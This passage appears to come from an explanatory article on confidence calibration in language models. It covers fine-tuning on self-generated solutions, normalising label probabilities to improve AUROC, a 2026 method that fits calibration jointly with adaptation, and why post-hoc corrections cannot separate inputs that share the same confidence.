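Fine-tuning a model on the original solutions to a set of grade-school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it on its own solutions, filtered for correctness, raised accuracy to 94.6%. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the experiment does not show whether calibration would also return on unfamiliar tasks.

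Part of the improvement in ranking requires no training. For questions that allow only certain labels, the paper's method divides the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all allowed labels. Together, this step and the same one for "Yes" and "No" verdicts raised the untuned model's average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.806.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits the calibration parameters and adapts the model jointly. It uses an entropy-based objective to limit overconfidence and the task objective to preserve the distinctions between answers.

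### Distinctions that a correction cannot restore

As the cancer example showed, a correction that receives only a network's confidence cannot separate inputs with the same confidence. In principle, it can separate inputs whose confidences differ slightly. If answers that are right 60% of the time had a confidence of 0.990 and answers that are right 90% of the time had 0.991, isotonic regression could separate the two groups with enough held-out labels, while a single temperature would leave their confidences close together. Rounding or noise in the outputs would erase this small difference. Recovering the distinction would then take information from elsewhere, such as the network's internal features or further training.
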